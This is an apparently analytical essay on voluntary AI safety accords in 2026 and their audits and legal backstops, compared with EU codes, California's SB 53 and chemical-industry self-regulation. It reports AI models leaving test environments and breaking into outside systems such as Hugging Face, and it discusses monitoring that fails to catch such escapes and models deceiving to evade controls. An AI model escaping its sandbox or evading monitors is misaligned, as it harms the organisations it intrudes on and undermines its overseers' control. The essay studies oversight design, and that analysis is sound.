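The text fills one page, followed by a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits:

| Layer | What it should do |
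|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal |
| Independent external auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls are working |
| Independent committee of the board of directors | Receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure the company fixes what they find |

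Suppose a company's monitoring software fails to detect that an AI agent has left its test environment. The internal team should find the failure and get the software fixed. If the team is too busy, or too reluctant to embarrass a manager, the auditor may still find the problem and report it directly to the board committee.

The accord's structure resembles the one American law requires for the accounts of listed companies. Managers run financial controls, and an outside firm audits the accounts and reports to a committee of independent directors. Unlike the accord, the law also defines independence, requires auditors to follow common standards, and lets investors read the auditor's opinion every year.

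The board committee could be the most useful layer. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team would not have helped if the same executives could ignore it, but directors who heard the warnings themselves might have intervened, depending on how independent they were. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the board.

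Most of the accord concerns procedures, but one clause commits companies to a result. It says they should ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Under a literal reading, a company breaks this promise the first time one of its models accidentally gets into someone else's network. This is the most demanding line in the accord, though outsiders may learn of a break-in only if the company or the victim discloses it. A company could also set up all four layers and still fail to prevent a break-in, which would be a case of means–ends decoupling.

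The accord doesn't require a company to hold back a model while it fixes a problem. In this respect it is weaker than the Seoul text, in which companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but said they were committed to the measures regardless.

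### Who signed and who did not

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving the keynote at its developer conference that day. The White House's later announcement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

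Amazon and Microsoft are the most notable absentees because both signed the 2023 White House commitments and the 2024 Seoul commitments. It is unclear whether they declined or were not asked. Nvidia's inclusion is harder to explain from the accord's text. The company mainly designs chips, although it also develops AI models and has published a safety framework. An auditor checking Nvidia's controls may have much less to examine than one checking OpenAI's.

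No foreign company signed. The signatories include all five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Index but none of the four foreign ones: Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France. The accord therefore does nothing to reassure a signatory whose main fear is that foreign rivals will cut corners.

### The incidents and the stalled legislation

The clause on hacking followed several disclosures that summer. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which their own models went beyond their test environments.

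By mid-September, members of both chambers of Congress had also introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most far-reaching was a Senate draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

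Hours before the companies signed, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections. The signing therefore cannot have caused the deadlock, though senators may have known the accord was coming.

A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who promised to keep pushing it. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) adds that two of Warner's other bills passed the Senate. Warner presumably tried to pass the safety bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can stop. If so, the objection is weak evidence about how the whole Senate would have voted. It is unclear how the bill related to the draft with the duty of care.

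These events fit the theory that firms restrain themselves to head off a law, but they don't prove it. The threat of legislation was real, and the signatories could point to the accord as a reason for Congress to wait. But Trump opposed federal legislation, so the companies had less to fear from Congress than the number of bills suggests. Three of the companies had also just had embarrassing failures, which gave them a reason to promise better controls whatever Congress did.

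By 1 August 2026, the administration had finished a separate voluntary framework for evaluating AI models, but it did not publish it. Outsiders cannot use the framework to judge whether tests by a company or its auditor are adequate.

### The deadlines agreed in December

The September text contained no dates. Within a week of the signing, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). In Trump's first term, Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial reporting by listed companies.

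The task force and the six companies agreed on a first set of deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five promises that apply to each company. The last two columns below assess how far an outsider could check them.

| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could check | What remains open |
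|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces a team | Its size and powers, and whether it is new |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names one | What the auditor examines and when it finishes |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself | How demanding it is, and whether the company can move its dates |
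| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Very little, unless the company publishes them | Who decides what counts as the minimum |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping its promises | Whether the company reports a meeting | What happens if the company aims to hold one and doesn't |

The dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which never got any. Open government commitments with clear milestones tended to make more progress. The White House also set these dates only 65 days after the signing, and the first ones fall four weeks later. The roadmaps may matter most, because each company has to announce its own and will presumably put further dates in it. If the roadmaps are specific, outsiders can compare companies, as the Sunlight Foundation compared the G8 action plans.

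Reports differ on how firm the deadlines are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes them as binding and says the companies will establish their board committees by the end of January. Stan calls the pledges voluntary and says the companies only aim to hold the board meeting. The reports may differ mostly in wording, since LaCasse also says that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a date.

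### What an audit might leave out

On the published terms, a company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract on 31 December with a small consultancy that it chooses, pays and also buys other services from. The consultancy could examine just the cybersecurity controls on one model, deliver its report in 2028 and show it only to the board.

Most companies will probably do better than this, but the published terms don't require it. The accord calls for an independent auditor without defining independence, and the December promise calls only for an external one. An auditor that hopes an AI company will hire it again may be reluctant to write a harsh first report. The Open Government Partnership, by comparison, has written rules on its reviewers' conflicts of interest.

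The scope of the audits is just as unsettled. The accord covers monitoring during training as well as deployment, and much of the danger may arise before release, when a company's own staff are testing a model. An auditor who sees only finished products would miss that danger. The companies have also yet to agree on common standards, so each auditor may have to judge a company's controls against that company's own standards, and two companies could both pass even if one had far weaker controls.

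Stan points out that the audits have no deadline. This matters more for AI than for open data. By the time Anthropic finished its laboratory trial of biological risk, newer models had surpassed the ones it tested. An audit that takes a year may likewise describe controls on models that the audited company no longer sells.

The auditors report to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to publish their findings. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a company's weaknesses would help an attacker. It would be much less risky to publish a short statement of what the auditor examined, whether the controls worked and how many problems remain. Without one, outsiders can confirm only that an audit took place.

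The accord has no stated penalty either. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The omission is notable because the FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers about their own practices. But it may not be significant, because Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump put in charge of the FTC in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force and attended its meeting with the companies.

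As of 6 December, none of the deadlines had passed, so nobody could yet grade the companies. A high completion rate in February would not be surprising, because most of the promises concern setting up a structure, and some companies had already planned parts of it. Before signing the accord, Anthropic had already promised a roughly annual outside check on its procedures. Russia similarly earned the top grade for its open data plan by scheduling work it had yet to do.

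### The case for the accord

Supporters disagree about how much the accord achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thought he was treating the job as done. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the accord a start. Amodei has been the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, so his signature suggests he thought a modest accord was better than none.

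Londono (2026) endorses the accord with more reservations in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He sees the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard and "in many ways a positive step", but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Speed is a good argument for the accord. The companies had promised to hire auditors by the end of the year, while senators were still unable to agree on a bill. Even if the next Congress passes a law quickly, regulators would need time to write rules and companies time to follow them. Audits that begin now could reveal practical problems, such as how much access an auditor needs, before the rules become law.

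The case for flexibility is weaker. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was elusive. A law that listed particular tests could become outdated within months, but Congress could instead require companies to have an annual independent audit and let auditors or a regulator choose the tests. Such a law would not need rewriting each time a new model appeared.

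Trump also argued that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. If outsiders can't understand the models, that is a reason to doubt the accord too, since it relies on external auditors. But under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls on a model work, which is more manageable than fully understanding the model, and a regulator could ask for the same assessment.

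The agreement to meet regularly may prove more valuable than it looks, because it gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a place to work out terms, at least among the American companies, for the joint pause they have conditionally supported. However, the accord does not require them to discuss a pause.

### The case against

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made the criticism that best fits the accord's text. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objected that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December deadlines require a company to have minimum standards by the end of January, but the company still decides what those standards are.

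Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, raised a broader objection in comments to NPR that Duball quotes. He argued that the harm can be reduced only through legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that push developers into unsafe decisions. "Only" is probably too strong, because an auditor who finds a broken control can reduce a risk without any change in the law. His point about the race is more convincing. A company that postpones a release to fix what its auditor found loses time to its rivals, and the accord gives it no assurance that they would do the same.

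The companies already face some legal risk outside the accord. OpenAI is defending a class action in California, which alleges that a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, violated a state law on computer access. Anthropic warned prospective investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A lawsuit can impose costs that the accord cannot, but usually only after someone has been harmed. Courts also have little experience with AI agents that act without specific instructions.

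Critics may get another chance in Congress. Democrats will lead the Congress that takes office in January 2027, and outsiders have begun to lobby it. In early December, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published a seven-point plan that included a standalone AI regulator and mandatory safety disclosures. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own views on regulation a few days earlier. Any bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The companies could tell legislators that the accord makes a law unnecessary, although by signing it they accepted that a law may eventually make sense.

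### The Dumfries House Principles

In early December 2026, leading AI developers also signed ten principles in Britain. Negotiations had begun two months earlier, after King Charles III invited companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft had not signed the White House accord, but it signed the British principles within days of the White House setting deadlines for that accord.

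The Dumfries House Principles are mostly statements of values. Developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", keep humans in control, protect the environment and respect fairness and human dignity. These aims are broader than those of the White House accord, which does not deal with the environment. But the principles set no deadlines, and LaCasse reports that it is unclear how far they bind the companies.

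An outsider can check in January whether Google has hired an auditor, but cannot check whether a model is honest by design until someone chooses a test and a passing score. xAI chose both in its framework when it set a limit on the MASK honesty test, though it then exempted its coding model.

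## Voluntary codes that were tied to law in Europe and California

The White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles have no legal backstop, meaning a law that takes effect or attaches penalties if a company breaks a voluntary promise. The European Union and California have each created one. Companies there still choose or write many of their own promises, but regulators can hold them to those promises. Companies therefore have more to lose by breaking a promise, and they may also be more careful about what they promise.

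The EU has been testing ways to tie voluntary codes to law the longest. Its code on disinformation began as self-regulation in 2018 and gained a legal role in 2025.

### The disinformation code before it had legal force

The European Commission, the EU's executive, initiated the Code of Practice on Disinformation, and platforms and advertising associations signed it. The Commission and several outside groups then reviewed the results. According to *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024), the reviewers largely agreed that some commitments were vague, the code had no measurable objectives, and nobody independently verified the platforms' claims. Without shared indicators, there was also little basis for comparing companies' reports.

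The European Commission's *Find out more about recent measures to strengthen the Code of Practice* describes guidance for closing these gaps, and in 2022 the signatories adopted a much stricter text. It has 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures. Each company chose which measures to accept, and the largest platforms report on theirs every six months using a common template. Commitment 27, for example, was to help create an independent body to vet researchers who wanted sensitive data. One of its measures was to help fund the body, and any company that accepted it had to disclose that funding.

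Mündges and Park examined the first reports under the new text, 859 pages published by Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter in early 2023. Even with Twitter excluded, explanations were missing or incomplete for 49% of the measures that called for them, and figures were missing or incomplete for 58% of the measures that called for figures. Asked about media literacy tools, Instagram described a campaign on topics such as privacy settings and screen time. Meta said of its warning labels, "we know this program is working," but gave little evidence.

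Twitter's report was largely empty and got the lowest possible grade throughout. The company left the code in May 2023, under its new owner, Elon Musk. Readers of the report could see a few months earlier that Twitter was losing interest. Such early warning is one benefit of regular reporting, even when nobody can compel a company to stay.

A thorough report did not guarantee good practice. TikTok's report had the fewest gaps of the five, but in *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026), fact-checkers who worked with TikTok rated the partnership's quality "very poor", well below Meta's and Google's. Only four fact-checkers had TikTok agreements to assess, compared with 18 for Facebook, so the ranking is uncertain. Botan has stronger evidence for the broader finding that fact-checkers across the platforms rarely learned whether their work had led to a warning label or reduced a post's reach.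 Botan calls this symbolic compliance.

Botan's evidence seems to overlap with *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, which reviews eight commitments for the first half of 2024. For that report, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a research network, checked the platforms' claims against outside sources, surveyed 91 experts and found only partial compliance. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network was harsher in January 2024, when it accused some companies of misrepresenting their policies to appear compliant (EFCSN, 2024). Its members have a stake in the matter, since many fact-checkers depend on money from the platforms.

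### Fewer promises as the law approached

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, including to elections. On 1 July 2025, the disinformation code became a code of conduct under this law. Signing is still voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), full adherence may now count as an appropriate way of reducing risk, and auditors check compliance with the code during the annual independent audit the law requires. If the auditor finds a problem, the platform has a month to act on the recommendations. Signing gives no immunity, and Euronews (2025) quoted a senior EU official as saying that it does not "presume innocence".

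In January 2025, during the conversion, the platforms submitted new lists of the measures they accepted. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared these with the 2022 lists and found that the average per service had fallen from 77 measures to 53, a cut of 31%. The table below totals the figures for each company's services alongside the grades that Mündges and Park gave for reporting.

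| Company | Grade for 2023 reports (1 to 3) | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (3 services) | 2.1 | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta (4 services) | 2.0 | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| Microsoft (3 services) | 1.9 | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok (1 service) | 2.0 | 114 | 72 | −37% |

Platforms made the deepest cuts to promises that involved outsiders. They cut measures supporting fact-checkers by 64%, those on political advertising by 55% and those supporting researchers by 52%, but cut measures on taking part in the code's own task force by only 5%. Every platform withdrew from Commitment 27, although work on the vetting body had already begun.

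Some of the companies' explanations were weak. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, said that fact-checking measures were disproportionate to its risks, but it had rated election misinformation and related risks as "high" in its own risk assessment. Google called the measures neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable". TikTok kept some of its fact-checking promises on condition that similar services did the same, much as Anthropic later made its promises to delay depend on its rivals.

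### Whether the law caused the cuts

The most direct evidence comes from LinkedIn, which cited "auditing challenges" when it withdrew from several measures and complained that terms such as "media literacy" and "critical thinking" were too open to interpretation. Those terms were just as vague in 2022, when no audit was imminent. The companies also knew then that the code might gain legal force, because it stated its aim of becoming a code of conduct under the DSA, but they shortened their lists of measures only when that was about to happen.

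Meta cut its measures by 9% for WhatsApp and Messenger, which in principle fall outside the DSA's scope, and by 15% for Facebook and Instagram. The larger cut for Facebook and Instagram is consistent with the law discouraging promises, but the difference is modest, and the messaging apps had accepted far fewer measures to begin with.

Politics could also explain the timing. A new American administration was taking office, and on 7 January Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Google, Microsoft and TikTok cited their bans on political ads as the reason for dropping the measures on political advertising.

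The platforms sought legal recognition for a separate code on illegal hate speech, which came under the DSA at about the same time, while cutting their promises on fact-checking. Agence Europe found this paradoxical. The hate speech code sets a target of reviewing at least two-thirds of notifications within 24 hours, and it also brought annual audits, so companies do not avoid every promise that an auditor can test. They may have found this one easier to accept because the DSA already obliges them to deal with illegal content.

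The approach of the law probably explains some of the 31% cut, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

The public doesn't necessarily lose information when platforms drop commitments. According to *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), by the fact-checkers' network EFCSN, some platforms were formally dropping commitments they had ignored for years. Suppose that in 2022 an average service accepted 77 measures and reported adequately on about half of them, or 39. If audits led it to report adequately on three-quarters of the remaining 53, the total would be about 40, and the public would learn roughly as much as before. But this treats all measures as equally important, and the platforms dropped some that let outsiders check their claims. EFCSN also objected that companies that had dropped the fact-checking chapter still presented themselves as signatories.

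### What auditors have found so far

It is too early to tell whether legal recognition has improved compliance. The first platform reports since the change cover the second half of 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) announced them in March 2026 but did not grade them. The first audits to include the code cover 2025–26, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Companies had not yet published all of that year's audits and risk assessments when Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed them in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December 2026.

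Earlier audits under the DSA give some idea of what to expect. In late 2025, 21 platforms published audit reports, and 19 of them received a negative overall opinion. Auditors gave a negative opinion on only 6% of individual obligations, but a single failure seems to be enough to make the overall opinion negative. Comparing platforms therefore requires looking at the separate findings.

A company can also reject its auditor's findings. Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, has rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for two years in a row. Pornhub argues that checking ages across the whole site would push people towards less safe alternatives. FTI disagreed, but Pornhub still refuses to introduce the checks, so any further pressure has to come from regulators.

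The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, ordering X (formerly Twitter) to pay €120 million for poor advertising transparency and a misleading verification badge. X had left the disinformation code two and a half years earlier, but it could escape the DSA only by leaving the European market. A member of the Open Government Partnership, by contrast, can end an inquiry by withdrawing.

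### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with an existing law, the EU's AI Act. The Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Companies with the most advanced models must also manage systemic risks. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

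Companies that sign the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but must show in its own way that it meets them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest for "overreach", according to TechInformed, which also noted that no Chinese companies had signed. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

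The list of signatories has shrunk slightly. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories that August, but the Commission now lists 21 companies that accept the whole code, plus xAI. The reason is unclear, though all the large companies Kroet named are still listed. As with earlier accords, a signature is little evidence of a company's record. Mistral, for example, signed the whole code without having published the framework it had promised in Seoul.

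Companies had less freedom to choose which parts of this code to accept than they had with the disinformation code. They could reject only whole chapters, as xAI did, whereas the platforms had picked from more than a hundred separate measures. Rejecting a chapter also gains a company less, because the legal duty behind it remains. xAI still has to meet the AI Act's requirements on copyright and transparency, but without an agreed method for doing so. This probably helps explain why most large Western developers signed a text that Meta considered more demanding than the law.

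### Enforcement of the AI Act by December 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and restrict access to the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the office can fine a company just for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Days before these powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

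The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler draws on his work as a lawyer for AI companies. He thinks the office expects a company either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the code is becoming the standard even for companies that rejected it.

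The first major test came in October, when the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, for more information about the break-ins they had disclosed that summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the law applies to models a company offers in the EU, but these failures happened during the companies' own testing.

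On 5 December, Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) relayed a report from unnamed sources that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Even if it does, a decision may take years. Many of the DSA investigations the Commission opened in early 2024 were still open at the start of 2026.

The incidents also showed how much regulators depend on company disclosures. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post.

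### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, ties the law to a company's promises more directly than either European code does. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover topics listed in the law, such as how the developer sets danger thresholds, protects its model weights and uses outside evaluators. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, but it violates state law if it breaks its own framework.

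Companies must have a framework if they have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers of such models have lighter duties, including publishing a report with each new model.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-ins of 2026 are not known to have hurt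 anyone, so SB 53 may not have required the companies to report them, although the White House accord has a clause about this kind of failure.

Only California's attorney general can sue a company under the state's AI law, for up to $1 million per violation. Under the EU's AI Act, the same company could be fined €15 million or more.

| | EU disinformation code | EU AI code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
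| Who writes the promises | The signatories, following Commission guidance | Independent experts | Each company |
| What a company can turn down | Any measure | The whole code or a chapter | Nothing, but it chooses its own thresholds and safeguards |
| Legal duty if it promises less | Reduce risks to society | Meet the AI Act's rules for its models | Publish a framework on the listed topics |
| Largest penalty | 6% of worldwide turnover, for breaching the DSA | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for breaching the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

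The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within weeks, when the Midas Project argued that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, which had set off the dispute over OpenAI's framework, also broke the law. OpenAI denied this, and it is unclear whether the attorney general took up the allegation. Before 2026, such a dispute could damage only a company's reputation, but now a court could decide what a framework's wording means.

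In August 2025, xAI decided to exempt a coding model from the company's own limit on lying. SB 53 came too late to cover that decision. A similar decision today could violate the law, unless the company changed its framework first. The law allows such changes, but the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days if the change is material.

### Whether AI companies promised less once the law applied

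The revisions that reviewers criticised at Anthropic and Meta both came within four months of SB 53 taking effect. The timing alone is weak evidence that the law prompted them, though the experience of the disinformation code might lead one to expect it. Anthropic gave other reasons for its change, and some companies had already made their promises conditional on what competitors did before California passed the law in September 2025. Unlike LinkedIn, which blamed audits for a weaker promise, neither Anthropic nor Meta is known to have blamed the law for one.

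Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and similar rules. A company with two documents can put the promises it is sure of in the one that the law enforces and its more ambitious aims in the other. This could let it retain a difficult promise that it might otherwise delete to avoid a lawsuit, but the promise that attracts the most attention may then be unenforceable. SB 53 offers some protection because it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

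The incentive to promise less is probably stronger in California than in Europe. SB 53 sets no minimum safety standard, so a developer that replaces a firm threshold with a vague one reduces its legal risk and loses little. In the EU, a company that promises less must still show that it meets its legal duties. The platforms cut almost a third of their measures anyway, perhaps because the DSA's duty to reduce risks is so general that they expected to satisfy it with fewer measures.

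SB 53 does bar developers above California's thresholds from going without a framework, though they can still make theirs thinner. Under the Seoul commitments, a company could fail to publish one without any penalty.

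## Which features could keep an AI accord from becoming symbolic

No law enforces most AI accords, so any pressure to keep the promises has to come from the accord's own design. The table compares five voluntary arrangements and SB 53 on seven features. The last column rates the evidence that each feature improves follow-through.

| Feature | G8 charter (2013) | Open Government Partnership | White House (2023) | Seoul (2024) | White House (2026) | SB 53 | Evidence that it helps |
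|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable text with an owner and a date | Named datasets and dates | Usually milestones and a responsible agency | Mostly vague, no dates | One date; companies choose thresholds | Five dated promises, no named owners | Fixed topics; companies choose thresholds | Moderate for milestones, weak for named owners |
| Dedicated money and staff | None required | In some plans | None required | Adequate resources promised, no amount | Internal team, no size or budget | None required | Weak to moderate |
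| Independent reviewer | None; members review one another | Standing reviewer, funded by the Partnership | None | Optional | External auditor that the company hires | None required | Moderate |
| Guaranteed publication | Yearly group report promised | Every review | Companies' reports on new models | Each company's framework | Roadmaps only | Frameworks and reports on new models | Moderate for exposing gaps, weak for closing them |
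| Cost of failing or leaving | None | Suspension, but members can leave freely | None | None | None stated | Up to $1 million per violation | Mixed |
| Rules for amending promises | None | National forum must agree | None | Publish the change and the reasons | None | The same, within 30 days, if the change is material | Very weak |
| Legal backstop | None | None | None | None | None | The law itself | Moderate, with a risk of thinner promises |

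No feature is rated "strong" because nobody has assigned charter designs at random, and signatories that accept demanding terms might have behaved well without them.

The evidence on wording and money comes mainly from open government plans, where commitments with clear milestones made more progress, as did plans with a budget. The budget finding probably matters less for the largest AI companies, which can easily afford an auditor. They may be more reluctant to give up staff time and computing power than money, so it would help to know how many people work on a company's safety controls and who can move them to other projects.

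There is almost no evidence on rules for amendments. Anthropic's changelog let outsiders trace how the company loosened its framework, but publishing the changes did not prevent them. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei has defended the 2026 rewrite as necessary for flexibility. That is a fair aim because safety tests go out of date quickly, but a company could keep its flexibility and still announce changes 90 days ahead and apply the old terms to any model already in training. This would make it harder to rewrite a promise just as it falls due. None of the accords in the table has such a rule.

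### Responsible Care

The best evidence on companies comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical manufacturers feared strict new laws, and by the end of the decade their trade association had launched a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention and process safety. Members assessed their own progress. In the early years the association required no outside audit and expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

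King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used 1987–1996 data on about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 firms from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then measured each plant's releases against what its size and industry would predict, so that they could compare members with non-members that did similar work.

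Members polluted more than comparable firms before the programme started. Afterwards, they improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), followed more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But when the two researchers studied accidents, they found that membership reduced them by about three a year for every 100 plants, a drop of more than two-thirds.

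One possible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while a routine release does neither. If so, an AI accord without sanctions might still help prevent conspicuous failures, such as a model breaking into another company's network. It would do less to stop a developer from gradually loosening its test thresholds, which does the developer no harm and which few outsiders notice.

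Responsible Care is a closer match for AI accords than any of the open government cases because its members were competing companies that had just suffered a public disaster and wanted to avoid regulation. But researchers could evaluate it only because federal law made both members and non-members report their releases. AI companies have no comparable duty to report every safety failure, and SB 53 covers only a narrow set of incidents. Without such a record, nobody could repeat King and Lenox's test on the White House accord.

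### Voluntary programmes as clubs

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash explain results like these by treating voluntary programmes as clubs. Members take on obligations that the law doesn't impose, and in return they share a good reputation that the programme can deny to non-members. That reputation lasts only if members behave better than other firms. A member that ignores the rules still benefits from it until people outside the programme find out, and then every member's reputation suffers.

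The value of membership depends on monitoring. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), Prakash and Potoski sort programmes by the strength of their "swords". A strong sword combines outside audits, publication of the results and sanctions. A medium sword has audits and publication, and a weak one has only audits. Responsible Care began with none of these. The 2026 White House accord has a weak sword, since it provides for auditors but doesn't require anyone to publish their findings.

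Outside audits can do some good even when the results stay private. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied ISO 14001, an international standard for how organisations manage their environmental impact. Outside auditors certify each facility, but nobody has to publish the audit. Certified American facilities still reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, after allowing for their earlier records. That is encouraging for the White House accord, but ISO 14001 auditors all work to one standard and can refuse a certificate, while the accord has no common standard yet and no certificate to refuse.

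Stricter terms may well drive signatories away, but they also affect who joins, as club theory helps explain. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade association programmes. Responsible Care attracted firms that polluted more than their peers, presumably because they had the most to gain from a better image. A forestry programme that expelled members for breaking its rules attracted cleaner firms.

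A small, strict accord can be worth more to its members than a large, lax one. But a dangerous model from a company outside the accord would still harm people, however careful the members were. The EU's AI code deals with this problem better than a free-standing accord can, because companies that refuse to sign it, as Meta did, still have to meet the requirements of the law behind it.

### Suspension in the extractive industries

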